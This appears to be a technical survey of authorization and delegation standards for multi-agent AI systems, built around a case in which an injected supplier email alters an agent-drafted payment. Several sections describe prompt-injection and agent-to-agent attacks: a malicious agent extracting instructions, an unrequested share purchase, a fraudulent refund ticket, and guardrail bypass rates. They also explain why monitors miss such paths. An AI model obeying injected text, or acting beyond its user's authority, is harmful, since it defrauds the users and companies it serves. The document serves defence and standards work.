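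Without separately signed evidence of earlier hand-offs, the receiving system also has to trust the current issuer to have preserved the chain faithfully, as *OAuth Actor Receipts*, a proposed addition to OAuth, points out. This is a small concern inside Maya's company, where the payment system already trusts the single login service that performs both exchanges, but a larger one when another company's login service rewrites the token partway through.

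Even an accurate delegation chain would not lead the investigator to the mail reader, because it records how Maya's authority was passed on, not how the attacker's text moved between agents. The mail reader had its own token with its own `act` claim, and the drafter's token contains no reference to the mail reader. To connect the two agents, the investigator needs an identifier that appears in both agents' requests.

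### Linking the requests that belong to one task

*Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) proposes such an identifier. A *transaction token* is a signed JWT that accompanies a request through an organisation's internal services and typically lasts for minutes or less. Each *trust domain*, a group of systems under the same security controls, has one service that issues these tokens. Every program that receives a token must pass it on unchanged with any further calls it makes.

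The token contains a `txn` claim, which identifies the transaction, and a `sub` claim, which identifies the user or program behind it. It can also hold details that must not change. In the draft's example, a customer buys 100 Microsoft shares, and the token records the action, the stock and the quantity. That token expires after six minutes, which would be long enough for Maya's workflow of four minutes and twenty seconds.

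If all four agents use the same transaction token, an investigator can search the mail, ledger and payment logs for one `txn` value and find both the mail reader's and the drafter's requests. This works only if each system logs the value. The logs must not contain the complete token, because a thief could copy it from a log and reuse it. Systems may log a hash (a fingerprint of the token) or the token's contents without its signature.

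A transaction token is weaker at identifying who acted. One claim identifies the program that requested the token, and that program would probably be the orchestrator. The payment system would then receive Maya's identifier and the orchestrator's, but not the drafter's. Programs must not use a transaction token to authenticate themselves, so the drafter's identity has to come from its own certificate, and the payment system has to log that identity together with the identifiers in the token. A program can ask for a narrower replacement token, and the issuing service must then preserve the chain of programs that requested the earlier ones. Tulshibagwale and colleagues treat the method for preserving that chain as out of scope.

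*Transaction Tokens For Agents* (2026), an individual draft submitted to the IETF, would add two fields to transaction tokens: one for the agent performing the action and one for the person or system that started it. The second field is optional for agents that operate independently, so some of their actions could still lack a link to a person.

The fixed details would probably not have stopped the bad draft. At 10:00 nobody has opened the invoices, so the first transaction token cannot contain the suppliers' account numbers. The issuing service may add values to a replacement token, so a company could have it add the account number after the ledger check. The payment system could then reject a draft with a different number. But the issuing service would have to get the number directly from the ledger, not from an agent that had read the attacker's email.

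### Carrying identity between organisations

A transaction token is valid only in the trust domain that issued it. Suppose Maya's company uses a bank service that checks whether an account belongs to the supplier, and the payment drafter needs to call it. The bank does not use the company's login service. *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues, 2026) describes how the drafter can still get access. The drafter first exchanges its token at the company's login service for a signed grant. It then presents the grant to the bank's login service, which issues an access token for the checking service. The grant and the new token both carry identity and permission details. If the bank has to call a third organisation, the same procedure is repeated at that boundary.

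Maya's company may also use outside applications that accept its single sign-on, which lets employees log in to many services with one account. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) describes how to connect these applications using the existing trust between each application and the company's identity provider. A program presents proof of Maya's login to the identity provider, which coordinates access to the other application's interface. This pattern, also called Cross-App Access, could help monitoring because the identity provider takes part in each new connection and can log which application requested access to which.

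A separate IETF group, Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE), standardises how programs identify themselves to each other. The mutual certificate check that SPIFFE supports covers one connection between two endpoints. Otsuka and colleagues note that if the connection ends at a gateway, the systems behind it cannot see the original caller's identity. A WIMSE proof token would let the caller sign each request, including its address and time, so that systems behind the gateway can check the signature.

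Several individual drafts deal with the `act` claim itself:

- McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, proposes one consistent way to represent actors across different kinds of token.
- Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define six profiles for preserving and checking a chain. Some disclose the whole chain, while others disclose only part of it or only the current actor. Disclosing less protects privacy, but it could leave the payment system with the drafter's identifier and no trace of the orchestrator.

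Anyone can submit an individual draft, so its existence does not show that the IETF supports it. A working-group draft has a group's backing but can still change. After the group agrees on the text, the IETF's steering group reviews it, and an approved document waits in the RFC Editor's queue for publication. The documents described above stand at different points in this process:

| Document | Version | Status |
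|---|---|---|
| Token exchange (Jones and colleagues) | RFC 8693, January 2020 | Published as a Proposed Standard |
| Identity chaining (Schwenkschuster and colleagues) | 17, 19 July 2026 | In the RFC Editor's queue |
| Transaction tokens (Tulshibagwale and colleagues) | 11, 30 July 2026 | Working group agrees; awaiting write-up |
| Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant (Parecki and colleagues) | 04, 21 May 2026 | Working-group draft |
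| WIMSE architecture | 08, 6 July 2026 | Working-group draft |
| WIMSE proof token | 01, 2 March 2026 | Working-group draft |
| Actor chains (Prasad and colleagues) | 01, 15 June 2026 | Individual draft |
| Actor profile (McGuinness) | 00, 30 April 2026 | Individual draft |
| Transaction tokens for agents | April 2026 | Individual draft |

The WIMSE versions are the ones Tulshibagwale and colleagues cited in July. Their working group aims to send the transaction tokens draft to the steering group in December 2026.

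Internet-Drafts expire after at most six months unless a new version replaces them. The listed version of McGuinness's draft had an expiry date of 1 November 2026, and the listed version of the actor-chain draft expires on 17 December. A company that builds its audit trail on either draft may have to rebuild that trail when the text changes.

### Whether existing standards are enough

In NIST's February 2026 concept paper, Booth and colleagues propose adapting standards that companies already use. Besides MCP, OAuth and SPIFFE, they list OpenID Connect, which adds user login to OAuth; SCIM, which creates and removes accounts across systems; and Next Generation Access Control, which represents access policies as a graph.

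The best argument for this approach is that many current failures come from not using these standards. NIST points out that companies can already issue short-lived tokens with narrow permissions that work only at a particular service. Maya's company could use a standard from 2020 to replace the sharing line in its payment log with the delegation line. Large deployments are also possible. Otsuka and colleagues report that the payments company Block runs SPIFFE, WIMSE and OAuth together in production.

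Booth and colleagues ask the public how to handle delegation when an agent acts on someone's behalf, and how to tie the agent's actions to a human authorization that the person cannot later deny. They also ask how agents can record their actions and intent in tamper-resistant logs. They do not say that the standards are sufficient as they stand.

Otsuka and colleagues are more pessimistic. They reviewed about 80 sources and graded ten standards, regulations and guidelines. They rated only the combined entry for WIMSE and SPIFFE as available for production, and it covers identity but not authorization. They rated OAuth as partial because it handles one hand-off well but not a chain of them. Their central finding is that no production-ready standard lets every system along a chain of agents trace the authority back to the person who started the chain.

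Their first reason is that no widely deployed token format carries a chain that each system can verify cryptographically. The second, which is harder to fix, is that systems have no shared vocabulary for comparing permissions. If the company's permission is "create drafts" and the bank's is "payment access", software cannot tell from the labels whether the second is narrower than the first. Otsuka and colleagues add that an MCP tool call carries no verifiable reference to the approval behind it. Even if Maya hands off to the drafter carefully, the payment system may be unable to verify the approval when a tool server calls it at the last step.

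The finding about chains is convincing, partly because people working on OAuth agree with it. Prasad and colleagues, who work at companies including Oracle and JPMorgan Chase, also object that token exchange permits nested actors but does not define how to preserve and validate the path.

Otsuka and colleagues go further and conclude that engineering effort alone will not close the gaps, and that identity systems for agents need to be designed from first principles. This is less convincing for delegation chains, because an IETF standard can supply rules for preserving and checking a chain, and drafts of such rules already exist. The ten documents they graded do not include transaction tokens or identity chaining. Their conclusion is stronger for intent, because no addition to the `act` claim would establish whether Maya wanted to pay this account.

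South writes in the OpenID Foundation's October 2025 paper that existing standards work well when an agent operates inside one trust domain while the user is present, for example when an assistant consults a company's customer database and project tracker. They fall short when agents work across organisations, act long after the user has left, or start other agents. They also do not support an agent that acts for several people at once. A token has one `sub` claim, so an agent answering a finance team in a shared chat has no standard way to represent everyone it acts for.

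Maya's workflow has features of both cases South distinguishes. She is present, and all the systems belong to one company, but the orchestrator starts other agents. South treats such chains of agents as a problem for the future, yet also identifies token exchange as the standard method where one central service manages permissions. Token exchange adds a request to the login service at each hand-off, which the payment drafter has time for even in a forty-second run. Formats that let an agent narrow a token's permissions without contacting the login service avoid this request, but make revocation harder.

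For this company, existing standards are probably enough to record who acted for whom. It needs one login service that requires an actor token at every exchange, and a payment system that logs the whole `act` claim. The standards are less likely to be enough once the bank joins the chain. Identity chaining can pass the details to the bank, but the bank would still have to trust the company's account of which agents were involved.

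The sources disagree less about asking people for approval. South suggests sending a request to the user's phone when an agent needs permission after the user has left. Otsuka and colleagues think this cannot keep up with the number of requests agents make, and NIST warns that people who receive too many will click "allow" without reading them. South acknowledges the same danger and recommends policies that approve routine actions automatically and require human approval only for unusual ones.

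NIST's project is still at the planning stage. Its comment period ran from 5 February to 2 April 2026, and the concept paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a conference session scheduled for 10 November. The NCCoE page lists the project's status as "Soliciting Comments" and a draft project description as a later step. NIST intends to produce a practice guide with example systems that it builds in its laboratories from commercial products. The concept paper limits the initial effort to agents that companies control and excludes external agents from untrusted sources, so the first guide may not settle how a bank should check another company's delegation chain.

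## How delegation creates access paths nobody approved

The attacker only sent an email and received no delegated authority, so they don't appear in the payment drafter's token. To find out how that email changed a payment, an investigator has to trace permissions and messages as well as delegations.

### Maya's workflow as a graph

An access path is a route through a graph whose nodes are people, agent instances, and resources such as mailboxes and databases. An edge runs from one node to another if the first can influence the second through a permission, a delegation or a message. A resource can influence whoever reads it, so permission to read a mailbox creates an edge from the mailbox to the reader. Permission to write creates an edge from the writer to the resource.

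Five edges lead from the attacker to the draft payment:

| From | To | Connection | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Invoices mailbox | Permission to send email | Always |
| Invoices mailbox | Mail reader | Permission to read | 10:00:10 to 10:01:20 |
| Mail reader | Orchestrator | Message with the invoice summary | By 10:01:20 |
| Orchestrator | Payment drafter | Delegation, and a message with the payment details | 10:03:10 |
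| Payment drafter | Draft payments | Permission to create | 10:03:10 to 10:03:50 |

One node is *reachable* from another if some sequence of edges leads to it. We can find everything the attacker can reach by starting with the attacker, adding every node that an edge leads to from the nodes found so far, and repeating until no new nodes appear. This adds the mailbox, the mail reader and the orchestrator, then the two agents that the orchestrator instructs afterwards (the ledger reader and the payment drafter), and finally the draft payments. With only the permission to send email, the attacker can reach these six nodes. The ledger isn't one of them, because the ledger reader can't change it. Released payments become reachable only if Maya releases a draft without noticing the wrong account number.

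No rule in the company's access policy lets a supplier influence payments, and an administrator who looked up the attacker's permissions would find only the right to send email. Searching for a path from supplier to payment is fast even on a large graph, but identifying the graph's edges is harder because the orchestrator chooses many of them while it runs. Finding a path also shows only that influence is possible. Honest suppliers' invoices follow the same path every month, as the company intends.

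### Why authorized steps can produce an unauthorized result

Someone could defend the altered draft like this:

1. Maya had permission to request draft payments.
2. She delegated that permission to the orchestrator, which delegated it to the payment drafter.
3. Every agent stayed within its permissions.
4. If every step has authorization, the result has authorization.
5. Therefore the draft had authorization.

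The first three statements are true, but the fourth, which is usually left implicit, is false. Each check establishes only that an agent may perform a certain kind of action, not that Maya wanted this supplier's money to go to this account. The fourth statement can be false when someone tricks an agent, an agent inherits too much authority, permitted reads together reveal something forbidden, or authority outlasts the reason for it.

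### The confused deputy

A *confused deputy* is a program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 account of an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. A compiler was installed in a protected system directory, and users could name a file to receive its debugging output. As *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) retells the story, the compiler could write to that directory because it kept usage statistics there. A user named the billing file, which was in the same directory, as the output file, and the compiler overwrote it even though the user had no permission to change it.

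*Proof-of-Continuity* defines a confused deputy by four conditions: a user lacks a privilege, the deputy has it, the user sends the deputy a request, and the deputy uses the privilege as a result. Maya's case meets these conditions if the attacker's email counts as a request to the payment drafter.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses a narrower definition, in which the person who lacks the privilege is the authenticated user who started the task. Its example is an employee who asks an agent for everyone's salaries, which the agent can read and the employee can't. Maya's case does not fit, because she started the task and is allowed to create drafts. A monitor built on this definition would compare the drafter's permissions with Maya's and raise no alert, because she has every permission the drafter has.

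An agent is also easier to confuse than a compiler. Tymshare's user had to put a file name where the compiler expected one, but Surapani and colleagues point out that an agent can take a request from anywhere in a document or email. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that developers generally don't train models to question the authority of whoever instructs them, so a sub-agent tends to treat a request from the agent above it as approved.

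### Authority wider than the subtask

Suppose the orchestrator passes its own token to the mail reader instead of a narrower one, and that token also allows creating draft payments. The mail reader only needs to read a mailbox, but it could create draft payments itself. The attacker's path shrinks from five edges to three, and neither the orchestrator nor the payment drafter has a chance to detect anything wrong.

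In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) simulated 2,000 randomly generated delegations in a synthetic environment with 8,100 possible actions. A compromised sub-agent with a broad token could perform all 8,100 actions, while one with a narrowed token could perform 1.5 on average. The broad token covered everything by design, so the more useful result is that narrowing the token makes the possible damage depend only on the size of the task, instead of growing with the company's systems.

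Dantuluri and Sundi, whose company sells a product based on the same principles, also examined three popular frameworks for building agents: LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen. They ran LangGraph and read the code of the other two, and found that none of the three limits a sub-agent's authority by default. They concluded from the text of MCP's authorization specification that it offers partial protection, because it ties each token to one server but doesn't narrow authority at each hand-off.

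Narrower tokens would not have prevented the altered draft, though, unless they also specified the account.

### Permitted reads that add up to something forbidden

A manager might be allowed to look up an employee's salary, performance score or disciplinary record, while company policy forbids a table that combines all three for every employee. If three agents each fetch one field and a fourth joins them, they produce the forbidden table even though no agent has exceeded its permissions or been tricked. Surapani and colleagues compare this to an old problem in database security, where a series of harmless statistical queries can reveal a protected record.

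*Semantic Intent Fragmentation* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 routine-sounding requests in finance, security and human resources, including one that produced this kind of combined table. An orchestrator turned each request into a plan of three subtasks. Two safety filters passed every subtask, but ten of the 14 plans, taken as a whole, broke company policy. No test used injected text.

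Reviewing the whole plan before any agent started caught all ten unsafe plans. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a plan only counted among the ten if the reviewing model had judged it unsafe. The same model approved all eight harmless plans it reviewed, which is encouraging, but the sample is small.

### Authority that outlives its reason

The payment drafter's token still works for 260 seconds after the drafter stops, even though no task needs it. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) cites an analysis by Parakhin in which the number of unauthorized operations grows with the agent's speed multiplied by the token's lifetime. At ten calls a second, a program with the drafter's token could make 2,600 calls in those 260 seconds. A limit on the number of uses would cap the damage however fast the program ran.

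A sub-agent can also keep running after the agent supervising it has ended, which *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes as an *orphaned instance*. If the orchestrator crashed at 10:03:20, the payment drafter could keep creating drafts for a task that nothing was managing. The paper also argues that when someone changes or withdraws a permission during a task, the change has to interrupt the agents already running.

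Tallam compares three points at which a system could check authority. A check at the start of the workflow misses anything that changes later. Checking at every access catches those changes, but may stop a workflow halfway and leave partial work to undo. A check before delivery keeps the result from the wrong person, but only after the agents have done all the work. In Maya's workflow, the drafts would also be in the payment system by then.

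### Why a monitor needs both graphs

Surapani and colleagues represent authority and information as two separate graphs. In Maya's delegation graph, authority runs from her to the orchestrator and then to each of the three sub-agents, so no edge joins the mail reader to the payment drafter. In the information graph, the two are connected through the orchestrator, and the attacker's line travels along that path. Information can also flow against the direction of delegation. The mail reader gets its authority from the orchestrator, but its summary affects what the orchestrator does next.

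A monitor with only the delegation graph would not flag the altered draft. With only the information graph, it would detect that an outside email had influenced a payment, but this is also true of every legitimate invoice, because the payment amount comes from the invoice, so the monitor would have to flag every draft or none.

With both graphs, the company can write a more useful rule. When an agent drafts a payment on Maya's authority, the amount may come from an invoice, but the account number must come from the ledger. This rule separates the altered draft from the legitimate ones. After an alert, the delegation graph shows which credentials to cancel, and the information graph shows which other drafts the same email influenced.

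*SafeFlow* (2026) combines the two in a single graph. Its nodes represent tasks, messages, tool calls and agent states, and its edges include delegations and messages. Each node carries *taint* labels, which record the sources that may have influenced it.

These labels are easy to lose because agents rewrite text. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment*, describe a note about a bug fix in a secret project called Titan. After two rewrites, the note mentions only better login security, so a search for the project's name finds nothing. They propose attaching labels to the source of the information instead of its wording, and giving every output the labels of all its inputs.

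This keeps labels from being lost, but it also spreads them to unrelated data. Once the orchestrator has read the mail reader's summary, everything it writes carries the email's label, including account numbers it copied correctly from the ledger. The rule about account numbers has to use labels on individual values, because using one label for the whole message would flag legitimate drafts too.

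### Paths that exist for minutes

Companies often scan their permissions overnight. A scan at 2 a.m. would find the rule that lets outsiders email the invoices mailbox, but none of Maya's agents would be running. Even a scan at a random time of day has a 1 in 720 chance of catching a permission that exists for two minutes.

To find this path, a monitor has to join edges from different times. The mail reader stops at 10:01:20 and the payment drafter starts at 10:03:10, so the whole path never exists at any one moment. Even if the company took a snapshot every second, none would contain it.

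It also has to keep them in order, because an event can only influence what happens after it. If the drafter had finished before the mail reader opened the email, a graph without timestamps would still show a path from the attacker to the draft, even though the email could not have affected the draft.

A scan can still check which paths the agents' designs allow. Surapani and colleagues propose an inventory that records which tools each agent can call, which data sources can influence it, which sub-agents it can create, and who is accountable for it. With this inventory, the company could see before the first run that the orchestrator connects outside email to payments. Because the same connection exists in every legitimate run, the inventory is more useful for reviewing a design than for detecting an attack.

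### Evidence from test systems

Researchers have exploited paths like these in several test systems. In 2025 Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated two attacks on agents connected by A2A. In both, a user asked a financial assistant for market news, and the assistant passed the request to a malicious outside research assistant. Before returning the news, the research assistant sent its own requests through the open session. In one demonstration, the financial assistant disclosed its instructions, its list of tools and the user's earlier conversation. In the other, it bought ten shares the user had not asked for. The research assistant had no permission to trade, but the financial assistant did, and it acted on the research assistant's requests.

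In an ordinary chat window, the user would probably have seen only the news summary. But the financial assistant's activity log recorded the extra exchanges, with 17 additional entries between the request for news and the reply in the first demonstration and four in the second.

Unit 42 recommends that users confirm sensitive actions through a separate channel that the model can't influence, and that agents end sessions that drift from the original request. It also recommends signed agent cards, which prevent impersonation but not the misuse of a genuine agent that someone has subverted. It did not measure how well these defences work. It found no flaw in A2A itself and had not seen the technique in real attacks.

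Unit 42's *When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents* covers Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service on which one supervisor agent can direct several others. The test used an energy-management application that AWS publishes as a sample, with the optional protections turned off. The attacker, an ordinary user of the chatbot, got the agents to describe their instructions and tools, and got one to file a fraudulent support ticket requesting a refund. Unit 42 found no flaw in Bedrock, and the service's built-in filter for prompt attacks stopped all the attacks Unit 42 had demonstrated.

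Both studies show that the attacks are possible, but neither reports how often they succeed. Bedrock's filter succeeded in the test but may not work at Maya's company, because the test attacker typed into the chat window, while Maya's attacker sent an email. A filter that checked only her messages to the assistant would never receive the malicious text.

*A2ASecBench* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) measured the success rates of six attacks. The tests adapted the A2A project's official sample system, in which a host agent coordinates three remote agents, to travel, healthcare and finance. Five of the attacks succeeded in every trial. The other used false agent cards to impersonate a genuine agent, and succeeded about 82% of the time. In each of those trials, the system had to pick the one genuine card out of eleven. Picking at random would have let the attack succeed 91% of the time, so the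 models did only slightly better than chance.

Two of the attacks that always succeeded depended on the host passing something on, which Li and colleagues describe as a confused deputy situation:

- A user got a remote agent to fetch an internal resource and return its contents. The attack counted as successful if a marker hidden in the resource came back.
- A malicious remote agent returned a document with a script meant for the user's browser. This counted as successful if the document arrived with its marker, so the 100% rate does not mean that a browser ran the script every time.

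Li and colleagues then added NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, a widely used filter. The attack on internal resources still succeeded in 23% to 48% of trials, depending on the field, and the script attack in 91% to 94%. They also advise instructing the host to reject internal addresses and remove scripts. The sample system is demonstration code, so these rates are a better guide to what developers get by default than to the risk at a company that has secured its agents carefully.

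Access control doesn't necessarily close the unapproved paths that delegation creates. *DelegateGuard* (2026) cites a test called OMNI-LEAK, in which private data leaked between agents even with access control in place.

### Whether checks at each system are enough

An endpoint check is one system's check of one request, as when the payment system validates the drafter's token. Tallam argues that endpoint checks are necessary but insufficient, because authorization in a multi-agent system is a property of the whole workflow. Even if nobody could trick an agent, the system would still have to maintain that authorization, a task Tallam calls *authorization propagation*. This includes determining whether each agent may pass on its authority, whether the user may see the combined result, and whether permissions granted at the start still hold at the end.

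Tallam derives seven requirements from this. Some only make endpoint checks stricter, for example by requiring a check every time an agent retrieves data. Others need a record of the whole workflow. These include limits on which data agents may combine and a way to find every result that came from an improper access.

A sceptic could reply that better endpoint checks would be enough. For Maya's altered draft, this is largely right. The payment system could compare the account number with the ledger and reject the draft without knowing that an email was involved. The other cases vary:

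| Case | What the endpoint needs to know | Can it find out by itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Altered account number | The supplier's number in the ledger | Yes, by looking it up |
| Authority wider than the subtask | The limits of the subtask | Yes, if the token contains them |
| Authority that outlives the task | Whether the task is still active | Yes, if it can query the task's status |
| Forbidden combination of reads | What the other agents have read, and who will get the result | No, it needs a shared record |

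If the supplier were new, the altered account number would move into the "no" group because the ledger would have no number to compare it with. The payment system would then need information about where the number in the draft came from.

Wu and Gong give a formal reason why some cases need a shared record. Suppose two workflows look identical to one agent, but only one of them breaks company policy. A check that uses only that agent's information gives both the same result, so it will be wrong about one of them. The proof assumes that such a pair exists, so it doesn't apply where a local lookup can tell the two workflows apart, as the ledger can in Maya's case.

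*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) fits both approaches into one framework, in which a policy decision depends on the agent's identity, the steps so far, the proposed next step and the state of the organisation. Ordinary access control is the special case in which the decision doesn't depend on the steps so far.

One paper describes a financial firm that must keep confidential deal information away from its traders. An advisory agent reads about a pending deal and then delegates a task to a trading agent. Both agents stay within their permissions, but the exchange can still breach the information barrier between them. An endpoint could detect this if it received the history of both agents. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments.

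Wu and Gong gave eight language models 160 tasks that would break company policy, with each agent knowing only its own department's rules. The models broke policy in 14% to 98% of the tasks. When a gateway also checked labels that travelled with the data, the range fell to between 3% and 6%.

Those labels also caused false alarms. In a test that added 40 legitimate tasks, the system caught 96% of the violations, and 93% of the tasks it blocked were real violations. These figures imply that it wrongly blocked roughly a quarter of the legitimate tasks, which a finance department would find hard to accept. Wu and Gong also assume that no attacker has compromised an agent, so their results cover innocent mistakes but not prompt injection.

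Tallam's own evidence comes from three failures on one commercial platform, none involving an attacker. In one, a gateway failed to restrict a user's session to a particular workspace and silently gave the user wider access. In another, the platform reported that it had set up this restriction when it had not. The third involved components whose builds nobody had verified. Tallam acknowledges that three cases from one system don't prove the theory. The two access failures arguably support stricter endpoint checks just as well, because the engineers fixed both by making the system refuse the request when the restriction failed.

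The workflow-level account therefore adds less to prevention than Tallam suggests. It helps mainly with combined data and with values whose origin an endpoint can't look up. It is more useful for recovery. If Maya's company discovers the malicious email a day later, the payment system can reject any new draft to the attacker's account. But to find the other drafts and summaries that the email influenced, the company needs a record that tracks the information through every agent that handled it.

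## Limiting authority at each hand-off

The payment drafter needs permission to create drafts but none of Maya's other authority. *Attenuation* is the rule that authority may shrink at a hand-off but never grow. A login service can apply this rule during token exchange by giving each new token a narrower scope, but the standard doesn't define how the scope should narrow. Muruaga (2026) points out in *Bounded Agents* that recording a delegation chain doesn't attenuate the authority passed along it. A token could correctly list Maya, the orchestrator and the drafter and still carry every permission Maya gave the orchestrator.

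Some token formats enforce the rule cryptographically, so an agent can narrow a token by itself but cannot widen it.

### Macaroons

A *macaroon* is a token of this kind, which Prakash traces to a 2014 paper by Birgisson and colleagues. Macaroons rely on HMAC, a function that combines a secret key with a text to produce a short code, the *signature*. Anyone who has the key can recompute the signature, but nobody else can feasibly produce it or work out the key from it.

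Suppose the payment system holds a secret key K. Maya's authority reaches the orchestrator with a limit of 10,000 dollars per draft, and the orchestrator passes it to the payment drafter with a limit of 500:

```
s0 = HMAC(K,  "Maya's reconciliation")
s1 = HMAC(s0, "each draft at most 10,000")   goes to the orchestrator
s2 = HMAC(s1, "each draft at most 500")      goes to the payment drafter
```

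Each added restriction is called a *caveat*, and the previous signature is the key that signs it. The drafter's macaroon contains the identifier, both caveats in readable text, and s2, but not s0 or s1.

When the drafter requests a payment draft, the payment system starts from K, recalculates all three signatures and compares the last one with s2. If they match, it checks the request against every caveat. A draft for 480 dollars passes both caveats, while one for 2,000 dollars passes the first but fails the second.

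An attacker who controlled the drafter could try to escape the 500-dollar limit in three ways:

- Delete the second caveat. The payment system would then expect s1 as the final signature, and the drafter has only s2.
- Change 500 to 5,000. The correct signature for the new text also requires s1 as its key.
- Add a third caveat, "each draft at most 20,000". The drafter can do this, because it can use s2 as the key, but it gains nothing because the 500-dollar caveat still applies.

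This works only if the orchestrator keeps s1 secret. If it passes on its own macaroon, the drafter gets the 10,000-dollar limit and no cryptographic check fails.

Prakash objects that any system able to verify a macaroon can also forge one. The payment system needs K to check a macaroon, and anyone who has K can create a new one with no caveats. The problem is small if only one system holds the key. Dantuluri and Sundi's prototype works this way, using a broker of about 160 lines of Python to check every tool call. It blocked the four threats they tested: a confused deputy, a stolen token, an attempt to gain extra privileges, and a compromised sub-agent. They designed both the broker and the scenarios, so the result is better evidence that the mechanism works as intended than that it would withstand a determined attacker.

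### Biscuit and the Agent Identity Protocol

Biscuit tokens use public-key signatures, so a system can verify a token without being able to create one. The issuer signs the first block with a private key. Each block contains a new public key, and the token's holder has the private key that matches the one in the latest block. The holder can add a restriction by using that private key to sign one more block, but it can't remove the last restriction without the private key that an earlier holder used.

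The difference matters once Maya's company works with the bank. With macaroons, the company would have to give the bank the secret key, and the bank could then create its own tokens. With Biscuit, the bank needs only the issuer's public key, which the company can publish.

Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) builds on Biscuit. Its tokens, called Invocation-Bound Capability Tokens, come in two formats. The *compact* format is an ordinary signed JWT for a single hand-off. A holder can't narrow it, because any change to a JWT invalidates the signature. The *chained* format is a Biscuit token for longer delegations. For the payment drafter, it could contain these blocks:

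```
Block 0  authority    from: Maya
                      scope: mail.read, ledger.read, drafts.create
                      at most 3 delegations, expires 10:30
Block 1  delegation   from: orchestrator/3c07  to: payment-drafter/8f21
                      scope: drafts.create
                      context: "draft payments for matched invoices"
Block 2  completion   drafts created: 3, fingerprint of the result
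```

The completion block is optional. The agent that did the work signs it, so the signature proves who made the report but not that the report is true.

Prakash measured both formats on one machine:

| | Compact | Chained, after five delegations |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 356 bytes | 2,196 to 2,448 bytes |
| Time to verify, in Rust | 0.049 ms | 0.745 ms |
| Time to verify, in Python | 0.189 ms | 0.447 ms |

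Each delegation adds 340 to 380 bytes. In ten runs with a real language model, AIP added about 2.4 milliseconds to a two-agent task that took 2.7 seconds. This overhead is therefore no reason to avoid attenuation, even for an agent that lasts forty seconds.

AIP also avoids registering short-lived agents. The orchestrator generates a pair of keys for a new sub-agent and uses the public key as the sub-agent's identity. This is quick, but the orchestrator has also held the private key, so a signature that appears to come from the payment drafter may have been made by the orchestrator.

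Prakash tested six kinds of attack 100 times each, and AIP rejected all 600 attempts. An ordinary JWT stopped four kinds, including forged and expired tokens, but missed attempts to delegate more often than the limit allowed or without stating a purpose. Each test repeats the same violation of a fixed rule, so 100 repetitions provide little more evidence than one. The JWT missed the attempts without a stated purpose because it has no rule requiring one. A malicious agent could also satisfy AIP's rule by writing a false purpose.

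### CAPMAS and SAGA

Two other systems limit different parts of a hand-off. Zhou and Zhang describe CAPMAS, by Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher, as a combination of attenuating macaroons and a step that selects the scope from the meaning of the subtask. *SAGA* (2025) instead limits which agents may talk to each other. Users register their agents with a central service, the Provider, and write a contact policy for each one. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (2026) explains how this works between two agents:

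1. Agent B asks the Provider how to reach agent A.
2. The Provider checks the contact policy that A's owner wrote and gives B a one-time key.
3. B uses the key with A to obtain an access token that A creates for B alone.
4. When the token expires, B has to go back to the Provider for another key.

| | CAPMAS | SAGA |
|---|---|---|
| What it binds | A set of permissions to a delegated token | An agent to its owner, and an access token to a pair of agents |
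| What it must trust | The step that selects the scope, and every system that verifies the macaroons | The Provider, as both registry and enforcer of contact policies |
| What it leaves open | Misuse of a permission that the token includes | What a permitted agent asks for once in contact |

In tests with several models and agents in different locations, SAGA added minimal overhead and didn't affect the agents' ability to do their tasks. But its contact policy wouldn't have kept the attacker out of Maya's workflow, because the attacker sent an email instead of contacting an agent.

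### Choosing the right scope

Cryptography can stop a scope from growing, but a person, a policy or a model still has to choose it. An altered draft for $480 would be within the drafter's $500 limit and would pass every check. Prakash accepts that the token layer does not address misuse within the granted scope.

Even a correct policy can lose detail when it is encoded in a token. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, permission to send one summary to Alice becomes a general permission to send mail. Maya's request loses detail in the same way when it is reduced to `drafts.create`.

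The company could add a caveat containing the supplier's account number. As with a transaction token, though, the service that adds it would have to read the number directly from the ledger.

In *DelegateGuard*, a trusted component outside the model translates the user's authorization into an initial grant that covers the purpose, kinds of data, operations and permitted destinations. Later hand-offs can only narrow the grant. This preserves much more of Maya's request than a single scope does, if the component translates it correctly. But like the first transaction token, the initial grant is created too early to contain the suppliers' account numbers.

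### Limits that add up

Attenuation also applies to each token separately. Suppose the orchestrator may draft payments worth 10,000 dollars in total and starts two payment drafters with a limit of 6,000 dollars each. Both limits are below 10,000, so neither hand-off breaks the rule, but together the drafters can draft payments worth 12,000. AIP has this gap because its budget is a ceiling written into each token, and the system that verifies the token doesn't add up what agents have spent.

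One solution is to split the budget. In *Concordat* (2026), whatever a parent gives a sub-agent is subtracted from what the parent has left. If the orchestrator has 10,000 and gives the first drafter 6,000, it has 4,000 left for the second. This is simple, but the arithmetic has to be right. An early version of *Concordat*'s software accepted negative amounts, so a parent could increase its own allowance by 1,000 by handing over minus 1,000.

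The alternative is a shared count. *Agent libOS* (2026) charges each use to the agent that acts and to every agent above it in the chain, so the two drafters would draw on the same 10,000. *AGENTCAP* (2026) writes the starting budget into a signed token and has a gateway track how much is left. It also requires the number of remaining delegations to fall at every hand-off, so no chain can continue forever.

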